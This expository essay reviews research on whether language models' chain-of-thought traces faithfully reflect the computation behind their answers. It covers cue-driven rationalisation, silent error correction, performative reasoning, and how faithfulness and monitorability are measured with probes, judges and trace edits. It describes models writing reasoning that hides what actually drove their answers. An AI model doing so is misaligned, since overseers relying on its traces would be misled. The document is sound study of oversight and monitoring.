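# Whether the gap between what language models say and what they compute is systematic and predictable

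## What a chain of thought is and how it can differ from the computation behind it

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to find that this side is 13 cm, adds the three lengths, and only then answers 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves accuracy. The steps also look like an account of how the model reached the answer, but that account can be wrong. A trace is one chain of thought, and a divergence is any mismatch between the reasoning written in a trace and the computation that produced the answer. Researchers have documented many divergences, and the open question is whether they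 follow patterns stable enough to make them predictable.

In an early demonstration, Turpin and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a few solved examples. In one version of the prompt, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). According to Chua, Rees and colleagues (*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, 2024), the models then often chose (A) on the new question too, and wrote reasoning that justified it. The explanations did not mention the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36 points on a suite of tasks, but the reordering may not have caused that largest drop, because Turpin and colleagues tested three kinds of bias, including a user suggesting an answer.

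The evidence comes from comparing the model's answers to the same questions with and without the pattern. If the answers shift toward (A) over many questions, the pattern must have shifted them. Someone who read only one trace would see an argument for (A), perhaps a decent one, and would have no reason to suspect that the pattern had influenced the answer.

### How a model produces text, and why the text matters to it

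A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Almost all leading models use a design called the Transformer, a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the text, using the lists that the layer below computed for that position and the earlier ones. Anything the model computes about a question exists first as activations, and each run adds only one token to the text.

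In this design, information moves up through the layers and forward through the text. A result first computed in a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out. Once "13 cm" is in the text, the next run takes it as input and every layer can use it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as a working memory and concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares writing out these steps to thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning.

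This argument is the best reason to expect traces to be informative, but it covers only tasks that need more serial steps than the model's layers can supply. On an easy question, the model may do all the work in its activations and not need the written steps. Even on a hard task, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the rest could stay hidden. They also acknowledge that a model could in principle use words with private meanings, although training on human writing makes ordinary usage the default.

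In 2023 a chain of thought usually came from an instruction such as "think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to write an extended chain of thought before they answer or act; OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) names GPT-5 Thinking as an example. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the developers reward good final answers. In the basic form of the method nobody grades the chain of thought, so training changes it only through its contribution to the answer. Korbak and colleagues see this as an advantage because an ordinary model's step-by-step text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else it writes, whereas a reasoning model's chain of thought may contain material that training would penalise in the final answer. That seems right, but the training does not reward accurate self-description either,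 so it leaves open how faithful the chain of thought will be.

Users often do not see the trace itself. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a provider may release a summary instead, and that summarising can remove hedges and changes of course and make the trace seem more coherent than it was. A mismatch between the summary and the computation may therefore come from the summariser. Experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid this problem because researchers can see both the raw trace and the activations.

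### Faithful, plausible, correct and monitorable

A trace is faithful if it correctly represents the causes and steps that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation. They also argue that people cannot establish faithfulness by reading an explanation and finding it good, since their approval reflects only how plausible it is.

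Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. If a model computes 7 × 8 as 54, writes 54, and carries the mistake into its answer, the trace faithfully records a bad calculation. A model can also copy its answer from a suggestion in the prompt and write a correct derivation that played no part in producing that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness tests to work without an answer key, because a key shows what the model should have done rather than what it did.

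Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions. The steps in the trace must affect the answer (causal relevance), the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning (causal dependence), the trace must disclose all the critical causes (completeness), and the reasoning must meet the standards of logic or of the field (soundness). The first three capture the idea of faithfulness better than soundness does. A model can reason badly, as Barez and colleagues concede, and a truthful record of that reasoning would be faithful but unsound.

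A faithful trace need not list every operation in the network. Barez and colleagues ask for a simplified causal model that gets the important factors and their relations right. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will therefore deviate from the real process on some inputs. They prefer to measure faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. If they are right, we would learn little from one more example of an unfaithful trace, and more from finding out where divergences are concentrated.

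Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from the trace what the model is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It depends on the monitor as well as the text, so a monitor that knows no French will fail on a trace written in French, even a perfectly faithful one. A trace can also be incomplete but easy to follow. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, a step that any monitor that knows the fact can fill in. They conclude that faithfulness matters for oversight only insofar as it affects monitorability, and that it is too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure. Putting monitorability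 first may be sensible for a working safety system, but faithfulness is still of interest because people who rely on a monitor would want to know which causes the text tends to leave out.

### Probes, judges and AUROC

Nobody can observe a model's computation in a form that reads like an explanation, so researchers measure faithfulness through the model's behaviour, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes. They change the prompt or edit the trace, then check whether the answer changes. Two other tools help them look inside the network and process traces in bulk.

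A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations, such as which option the model will choose. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model used it. Li and colleagues encountered this limitation with a DeepSeek model on 200 code-security tasks. Their probes could tell whether a trace contained a given reasoning step, but classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. To test whether the model used the information, they removed the component of the activations that the probe relied on for one step, identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random components, which is only suggestive evidence that the model used the information.

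Researchers usually score probes and other detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. Li and colleagues' probes averaged between 0.84 and 0.98, but even with a high AUROC, it can be unclear what a detector has picked up.

A judge is a language model that researchers prompt to rate or classify another model's trace. Judges make it practical to label thousands of traces, but their reliability varies widely with the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used a judge only to label whether a trace supported Yes, No or neither, and a second, stronger judge gave the same label on 99.3% of responses. Li and colleagues used a jury of three OpenAI models to label whether a security analysis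 was correct. The jury scored between 0.16 and 0.29 against human labels on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, even though it was given the reference answer. Two humans who labelled one model's analyses had a kappa of 0.56 with each other.

### Four kinds of divergence

An unmentioned influence is a factor that changed the answer but does not appear in the trace. The (A) pattern was one. In such experiments the factor is typically a cue, which is something in the prompt that can sway the model, such as a suggested answer. Chua and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5 was asked about oil spills. With a neutral prompt, it wrote that spills typically reduce the nutrients available, which supported option A. When the prompt was biased toward B, it wrote that oil can break down and on balance increase the nutrients for plants. Traces like this are faulty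 because they omit the influence, though each sentence might be correct on its own. Later experiments have tried many other cues on newer models.

Post-hoc rationalisation is reasoning written to justify an answer that something else had already determined. It often accompanies an unmentioned cue, as in the oil example, but it can occur without one. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered No in 198 of 200 runs, and the reason given in the trace they reproduce is that India lies in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. They then asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. The same reasoning implies Yes, but the model answered No in 126 of 200 runs. The reason given in one trace was that places on different continents are not south of one another in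 any meaningful sense.

The model seems to have favored No before it considered the geography. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that a change of wording might also change which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then determine the answer. But they also report that probes could partly detect the bias in the activations before the reasoning began, which is evidence against this explanation.

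Performative reasoning is step-by-step text that a model keeps producing after it is internally confident of its answer, without disclosing that confidence. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for it in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two open-weight reasoning models. They trained probes to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations at any point in the trace, and had another language model judge whether the same stretch of text pointed to an answer yet. On easy questions that mostly called for recall, the probes could predict the final answer much earlier in the trace than the second model could identify it from the text. The considerations in such a trace may all be true and relevant, but the trace is misleading because it makes the model appear undecided.

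The last kind is the silently corrected error, where the trace contains a mistake but the final answer is correct, and no text in between acknowledges the correction. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) classifies a recovery as faithful if the model explicitly identifies the error and unfaithful if it does not. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, produced silent corrections by planting arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning. In one case, they inserted "3 + 4 = 6" into a trace of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The error carried through the remaining written steps to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

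Phan and colleagues tested three DeepSeek-R1 models on school-level word problems with errors planted in the trace. The models recovered silently in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. Memorised answers do not seem to explain this, since the models also recovered on new problems written for the purpose. Silent correction was rare without planted errors, at least on these mathematics problems. A wrong conclusion in the trace was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of runs for any model.

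## What "systematic" and "predictable" mean here

Any of these divergences could be common without following a pattern. Suppose a model failed to mention the cue in half of the runs that the cue influenced, regardless of the cue or the question. Its traces would be unreliable, but the omission rate would be all there was to learn about them. Researchers who call divergence systematic mean that it does follow a pattern, and the word can refer to at least three different claims.

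### Selective, repeatable and shared omissions

The most modest claim is that omissions are selective, meaning that models leave out some causes of an answer more often than others, whereas random omissions would affect all causes equally. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared three cues on three small open-weight models. The first was a sentence attributing the suggested answer to a Stanford professor, the second gave the answer in XML metadata, and the third marked it with black squares, which also marked the right answers in the solved examples. The omission rate, the share of runs influenced by the cue whose trace does not acknowledge it, was at least 80% for every cue and model, and close to 100% for the metadata and the squares.

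A different claim is that omissions are repeatable, meaning that the same model diverges again when it gets the same question again. Sampling involves chance, so a single unfaithful trace might not recur. Arcuschin and colleagues checked this with reversed pairs of questions like the one about the Ajay River. They flagged a pair when the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 points and the errors followed its general bias toward Yes or No on that type of question. For the eight models with the lowest rates of flagged pairs, they then collected 100 responses per question, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria. Some pairs would drop out even if the underlying biases were stable, because a pair that crossed the threshold by luck tends to fall back below it.

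Arcuschin and colleagues also found that shortcuts recur in competition mathematics, where models sometimes reach a correct answer through a plainly illogical step and do not acknowledge it. For example, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers, it tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. When the researchers generated new responses to questions with confirmed shortcuts, 65% contained a shortcut again, against a baseline of 18.8%.

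An omission can be repeatable without occurring every time. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question, kept those that switched to the suggested answer, and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the cue. With the professor cue and 16 traces, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for two Llama models. With the metadata and squares cues, it hardly rose as k increased. They interpreted the steady rise with the professor cue as a sign that the cue had shaped the reasoning in every run and that the written account, being shorter, sometimes omitted it.

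The rise alone cannot show that. If every trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. With a 0.5% chance per trace, it would be 8%, and the curve would look almost flat. The results therefore fit a simpler description, in which each cue has its own disclosure rate and the professor's is much higher. This difference is good evidence of selectivity, but the exact rates are doubtful because the judge detected only 31% of the traces that mentioned a cue according to human labels.

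The most ambitious claim is that the pattern is shared, meaning the same ordering of causes or tasks holds across models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models from eight families on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cue was a preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook, placed either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool, such as an email search. It was either explicit, stated in a summary, or implicit, so that the model had to infer it from raw emails or browsing history.

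They looked at answers that followed the preference and counted how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. In all 15 models, traces recorded this decision more often for explicit cues than for implicit ones, and more often for cues in the user's message than for cues from a tool. Models in the same family resemble one another, so the 15 results are not independent, but the same ordering across eight families is unlikely to be due to chance.

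### Two rates behind one count

The share of runs in which a cue changes the answer without appearing in the trace is the product of two rates:

share of runs with a hidden influence = influence rate × omission rate

The influence rate is the share of all runs in which the cue changes the model's answer to the one the cue suggests. Suppose a cue influences one model in 40% of runs, and the model doesn't mention the cue in 25% of those. In 1,000 runs, the cue changes 400 answers and goes unmentioned in 100 of them. Suppose the cue influences a second model in only 12.5% of runs, but that model doesn't mention it in 80% of those. The cue then changes 125 answers and again goes unmentioned in 100. For both models, the cue has a hidden influence in 10% of all runs.

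We need one explanation for why the cue so easily sways the first model, which usually discloses it, and another for why the second model, which is rarely swayed, doesn't mention the cue in its traces when it is. Training that made the first model harder to sway would reduce the number of undisclosed influences even if its rate of disclosure stayed the same.

Gema and colleagues use a similar formula. They multiply the share of answers that follow the preference by the omission rate, which is the share of those answers whose trace records no decision to tailor them. The product is the overall share of unrecorded influences, and in their results it did not always rise with the omission rate. There were 30 comparisons between explicit and implicit cues, counting the two places for the cue separately. The omission rate was higher for the implicit cue in all 30, but the product was higher in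 only 28. In the other two, the models must have followed the implicit cue less often, by enough to cancel the difference in omission rates.

Omission rates are also hard to compare across models, because each model's rate comes only from the runs in which the cue worked. A model that rarely follows the cue may do so mainly on questions where it was already uncertain. If the 25% and 80% in the example came from different sets of questions, differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

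### Shared patterns and interactions

Averages over models can hide whether a pattern is shared. The omission rates below are invented.

| | Cue A | Cue B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 30% | 70% |
| Model 3 | 70% | 30% |
| Average of models 1 and 2 | 25% | 65% |
| Average of models 1 and 3 | 45% | 45% |

Models 1 and 2 omit the cues at different rates, but both omit cue B 40 points more often than cue A. Someone who had studied only these two models could reasonably expect a new model to omit B more often as well. Averaged over Models 1 and 3, the omission rate is the same for both cues, but only because the choice of cue makes a large difference to each model in opposite directions.

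Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the cue depends on the model. It doesn't imply that the omissions are random. Model 3 might produce the same 70% and 30% in every test, and its omissions would then be selective and repeatable without being part of a shared pattern. Averages can also make a pattern look shared when it isn't. If one model omitted the two cues at rates of 10% and 90% and another at 50% and 40%, the averages would be 30% and 65%, even though only the first model omitted the second cue more often.

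Gema and colleagues found both situations. The orderings by explicitness and by location held in every model. But when they compared an implicit cue in the user's message with an explicit cue from a tool, 12 models disclosed the user's cue more often and three disclosed the tool's cue more often. The three exceptions were the two GPT-OSS models and the smallest of three Gemma 4 models, so knowing a model's family would not always have been enough to predict the order.

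The size of a shared effect can also vary widely. The gap in disclosure between user and tool cues was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. When a second judge from another developer scored the same traces, the main orderings stayed the same, but the absolute rates and some of the rankings between models changed. For now, it is safer to say which cue models disclose more readily than to say how large the difference is or which model discloses the most.

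### Forecasting a rate and recognising a trace

"Predictable" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that someone could forecast a rate from features of the task and the model before running the model. For example, they might forecast that a model will omit metadata cues in about 90% of the runs those cues influence. Stable selective omissions make such forecasts possible when researchers have already measured the same model and cue. Arcuschin and colleagues found such stability in GPT-4o-mini. Between 12.7% and 13.7% of its question pairs were unfaithful at each of three sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of tokens is. The rates for individual question types also had correlations of at least 0.97 between temperatures.

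Accuracy can be a poor predictor of unfaithfulness, even though a model that knows the facts might be expected to invent fewer reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had broadly similar accuracy on these questions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about four times the rate of unfaithful pairs (1.84% against 0.45%).

"Predictable" can also mean that someone could recognise an individual unfaithful trace after the model has written it. Accurately forecasting how often such traces occur is not enough for this. If an auditor correctly expects a hidden influence in 100 of 1,000 runs but knows nothing else, every trace gets the same score of 10%, and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The auditor could label every trace faithful and be right 90% of the time without catching any of the 100 affected traces.

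Unfaithful traces can be hard to recognize. With the reversed questions, the contradiction appears only when the two traces are compared. Trace length does not help identify them either, since its correlation with unfaithfulness was 0.009. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest using probes on early activations, or simple statistics of the answers, to flag types of question on which a model leans strongly toward Yes or No. They have not evaluated the idea, and it would identify risky questions more directly than it would identify unfaithful traces.

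Either ability is much more useful if it transfers to models and cues that weren't used to develop it. A forecast fitted to models 1 and 2 in the table would fail on model 3, however many samples it was based on, because more samples from the same two models don't show how a third one differs. Transfer can also be partial. Someone who had seen the results for 14 of the 15 models in Gema and colleagues' study would have guessed correctly that the last one disclosed user cues more often than tool cues, but could have been far off about the size of the gap.

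### The argument that divergence is systematic

Barez and colleagues claim that unfaithfulness is "a systematic phenomenon with identifiable patterns" and not an occasional anomaly. They support this empirically by collecting documented divergences and sorting them into kinds, and theoretically by explaining why Transformers should be expected to produce them.

The argument starts from the number and variety of documented cases, including the reordered options of Turpin and colleagues and an experiment by Chen and colleagues that put an answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the injected answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Zaman and Srivastava object that silence about a cue may only mean that the trace is incomplete, since any short text must leave out most of a large computation. Barez and colleagues accept that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.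 The objection affects what to call these omissions, but they could still form a pattern, because an incomplete account can leave out the same things every time. The greater problem for the argument is that high omission rates show only that divergence is frequent.

Barez and colleagues sort the cases into three failure modes: rationalising an answer that a bias in the prompt produced, silently correcting an error, and using a latent shortcut. Their example of a shortcut comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup.

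This classification is useful, but anyone can sort errors into kinds after the fact, even random ones. Showing that traces are selective would require comparing the causes they omit with the causes they include. The addition example comes closest, because the model reported a familiar procedure and left out an unfamiliar one, but it is one example from one model.

The theoretical part starts from the fact that many components of a Transformer work at once, whereas a trace is a single sequence of words. To solve 24 ÷ 3, a network may simultaneously recall the result, place 24 in the multiplication table for 8 and carry out the division. Barez and colleagues draw on work by Dutta and colleagues to conclude that a trace can describe at most one of these routes. If so, traces will nearly always be incomplete. But this does not determine which route a trace will describe, because a model could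 pick one at random each time.

They add that the routes are often redundant. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, the model still answers 12, which they take as a sign that the written step had little effect on the answer. But the model may have used the step in the original run and recalled the answer from memory only when the step was missing. Redundancy explains why deleting a step often doesn't change the answer, but it also makes deletion a poor test of whether the model used that step in the original run.

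The last premise is that the mismatch will persist in other models. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence on mechanisms comes from small models such as Llama 2 7B, but argue that it should carry over because the basic architecture is the same. The shared architecture is a reasonable ground for expecting some divergence in every Transformer, but it cannot explain why Transformers differ. For example, Barez and colleagues cite a result by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned cues 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 7%.

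Together, the premises make a good case that divergence is widespread and has causes that will not disappear by themselves. They give some support to the claim that omissions are selective. The best evidence for repeatability comes from the resampling tests of Arcuschin and colleagues, but Barez and colleagues cite that work for its examples of divergence, not for those tests. The argument does not show that models share an ordering, because that would require measuring the same set of causes or tasks in many models.

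The stronger claims seem to warrant some caution, because the paper's position has changed between versions. In a 2025 version, Barez and colleagues said they had identified the conditions under which unfaithfulness is most common, including complex multi-step reasoning. The 2026 version no longer lists this among its contributions. It suggests instead that traces may be more faithful on challenging tasks, where the model needs the written steps, and it leaves open whether unfaithfulness is predictable for individual questions or only for whole tasks. To find out, researchers would have to run causal tests on a large number of traces for every task.

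Boppana and colleagues are more pessimistic about prediction. They write that unfaithful traces are well documented but that predicting how and when they will occur "continues to be difficult". The three failure modes can exist even if it is hard to predict when each will occur. Boppana and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the available tools. Most methods for studying a network's internals are applied to single tokens or layers and scale poorly to long traces, and generating many alternative continuations of a trace can take too much compute with large models. Better tools might remove these obstacles, so the remark is not evidence that divergence lacks a pattern. Their results also support a coarse forecast, since both models reasoned less performatively on graduate-level science than on the recall questions.

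## How divergence is measured, and why the measurements disagree

Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged planted answers 39% of the time. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) asked the model similar questions and found acknowledgment rates of 94.8% with one method of classifying the traces and 74.8% with another. Young used different prompts and a different version of the model, which may explain part of the difference from Chen and colleagues' result. But Young's two rates come from the same 1,193 traces, so the 20-point gap between them can only come from the classification method.

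Nobody can read the computation directly, so every measure of faithfulness relies on something researchers can observe instead, such as whether the trace mentions a cue or whether the answer changes when they edit the trace.

### Acknowledgement of a planted cue

Most claims of unfaithfulness rest on omission rates from one kind of test. Researchers plant a cue, then check whether it appears in the traces of runs where the model switched to the cued answer. The advantage is that they know one likely cause of the answer, the cue they planted.

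The test assumes that the cue caused every switch, that the classifier can recognise an acknowledgement, and that a trace without one is unfaithful. It also doesn't check the rest of the trace, so a trace that credits the Stanford professor would count as faithful even if every other step were made up.

### Edits to the trace

Researchers can also change the trace and see whether the answer changes with it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed four such tests and ran them on a 175-billion-parameter assistant. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question, most three to six sentences long.

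In the early-answering test, researchers cut the reasoning trace after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. If that answer already matches the final one, the remaining sentences did not change it. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

The test cannot distinguish a model that has settled on its answer from one that has a guess and then checks it, so it does not show that the remaining sentences are post-hoc. If the check confirms the guess, the answer stays the same, even if the same check would have overturned a wrong guess on a similar question.

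In the added-mistakes test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer in this case clearly depended on the text.

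An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or noticed the mistake. The DeepSeek-R1 models that silently recovered from planted errors in Phan and colleagues' experiments would appear, on this test, not to have used their traces.

The blogger nostalgebraist makes this objection with a thought experiment in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). Suppose a machine takes over your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. It releases you just before you name the main language of Paris. If you say "French", you are telling the truth, but the experimenter records you as unfaithful. The problem is worst on easy questions, which the model can answer correctly without the trace. A model's response to words it would never have written also seems unlikely to tell us much about the traces it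 writes by itself.

The remaining two tests measure accuracy. Lanham and colleagues used a model that had not seen the question to paraphrase parts of the trace, in case the original wording carried hidden information. Accuracy stayed about the same. They also replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, in case the model only needed the extra computation that more tokens allow. The dots did not improve accuracy. These results count against two explanations of why a chain of thought helps, at least for the model tested, but they do not show that any particular trace was faithful.

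On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other question set except AQuA. A trace can evidently change many answers without improving them on balance. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models usually depended less on their traces. They acknowledge that they cannot say how much weight each test deserves without independent access to the model's real reasoning.

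### Direct and indirect effects of a cue

A cue can change the answer directly, when the model uses the prompt as it gives its answer, or indirectly, by changing the trace, which then changes the answer. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much each route contributes.

Zaman and Srivastava do this by mixing prompts and traces. They take one trace that the model wrote without the cue (the old trace) and one that it wrote with the cue (the new trace), and compare the probability p that the model gives to the cued answer:

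direct effect = p(cue, old trace) − p(no cue, old trace)

indirect effect = p(no cue, new trace) − p(no cue, old trace)

Suppose the cued answer has a probability of 10% with the old trace and no cue. Adding the cue while keeping the old trace raises it to 25%, so the direct effect is 15 points. Inserting the new trace without the cue raises it to 60%, so the indirect effect is 50 points. The two need not add up to the whole effect of the cue, since the cue and the new trace may reinforce each other. Both effects are averaged over many questions.

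The method pairs each prompt with a trace the model wrote for a different prompt, which never happens in ordinary use. Like the other edits, it assumes that the model processes a transplanted trace as it would one it wrote for the current prompt.

### Information flow

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted measures that need no planted cue. They start from the idea that information relevant to the answer should travel from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, with no shortcut from P to A. This gives them three requirements:

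- Sufficiency: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

The sufficiency measure uses an outside model that sees only the trace. The other two measures block the answer's access to either the prompt or the trace and track how far the model's probabilities for the answer move. A gradient-based version measures how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token's representation. If most of the sensitivity falls on the prompt, the model is probably taking a shortcut by answering from the prompt rather than the trace.

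To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on graduate-level science questions in which a cue had changed the answer. According to four judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the cue in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the necessity measure based on blocking the trace ranked the DeepSeek model as significantly more faithful. The corresponding completeness measure had a different problem. When they tried it on a model trained to repair code, it varied with how certain the model was of its answer.

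The validation compares only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly. The validation also uses acknowledgement as its standard, so it cannot show that the new measures are better than acknowledgement.

The first two requirements also have a conceptual problem. If a trace argues for B and concludes with B, it leaves little doubt about the answer, and the prompt provides little more information about it. The trace can therefore be sufficient and complete in this sense without mentioning the cue that made the model favor B.

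### Human labels

People can check a judge's accuracy by labelling the same traces themselves. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 traces from runs in which the answer had switched, and their judge, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with them on 80. The error rates they report imply that 16 of the 100 traces acknowledged the cue, and that the judge found 5 of those and wrongly flagged 9 others. A judge that always answered "no acknowledgement" would have agreed with them on 84. They also tried GPT-4o, which found only 4 of the 16 but agreed with them on 87 traces because it raised fewer false alarms.

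As a judge, GPT-OSS-20B made errors that nearly cancelled out. It counted 14 acknowledgements instead of 16, so it estimated the omission rate at 86% instead of 84%. A judge can therefore estimate a rate well while being almost useless for identifying which traces contain an acknowledgement. But the errors may not cancel for every cue and model, and comparisons between cues are only reliable if they do.

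Human labels are weaker evidence of whether a trace is faithful, because an annotator sees the same text as the judge and has no better view of the computation. Scores based on removing steps agree poorly with these labels, and either the scores or the labels could be wrong.

### Three classifiers on the same traces

Young tested how much the classifier matters when everything else stays fixed. The data came from 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, which answered 498 multiple-choice questions with five types of cue. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the wrong answer that the cue suggested. Young then classified all of these traces in three ways:

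- A pattern matcher searched for 38 kinds of phrase, such as "the professor suggested". It found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of traces.
- A pipeline used the same patterns, then passed the traces without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. This gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, judged whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer. This gave 69.7%.

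The pattern matcher's figure of 74.4% may be unreliable. It matches Young's breakdown by model, but the breakdown by cue implies about 82%. The other two figures match both breakdowns.

The measurements differ much more for particular cues than they do overall. In the table, a sycophancy cue is a person suggesting an answer, and a consistency cue is a statement that the model gave that answer before. A metadata cue reveals the answer in data about the question, a grader cue reveals it in grading code, and an unethical cue presents it as information from unauthorised access.

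| Cue | Influenced runs | Acknowledged, pipeline | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce. If they give the same label in a share p₀ of cases, and would do so in a share pₑ if their labels were unrelated, then

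κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the sycophancy cue, the pipeline and Sonnet gave the same label to 56.5% of traces. The pipeline found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of traces and Sonnet in 53.9%, so their labels would match about 53.7% of the time by chance (0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

The pipeline found an acknowledgement in 883 traces where Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened only twice. The pipeline therefore accepted almost every trace that Sonnet did, as we would expect if both detected the same thing and Sonnet had a stricter standard. Given how often each classifier found an acknowledgement, kappa could hardly have been higher than 0.06, so its low value does not show that the labels are mostly noise. For the metadata cue, however, each classifier found an acknowledgement in many traces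 where the other did not (151 for the pipeline and 297 for Sonnet).

Young illustrates the stricter standard with a trace that mentions the professor's suggestion of B, then presents B as the result of careful analysis. The pattern matcher counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not, because the trace treats the suggestion as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible, since the pattern matcher measures whether the trace mentions the suggestion and Sonnet measures whether the trace presents the answer as depending on it.

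Sonnet's reading seems more accurate for judging faithfulness. If the suggestion changed the answer, a trace that mentions it but attributes the answer to independent analysis is wrong about the cause. The mention may be enough for a human overseer, who then knows where to look.

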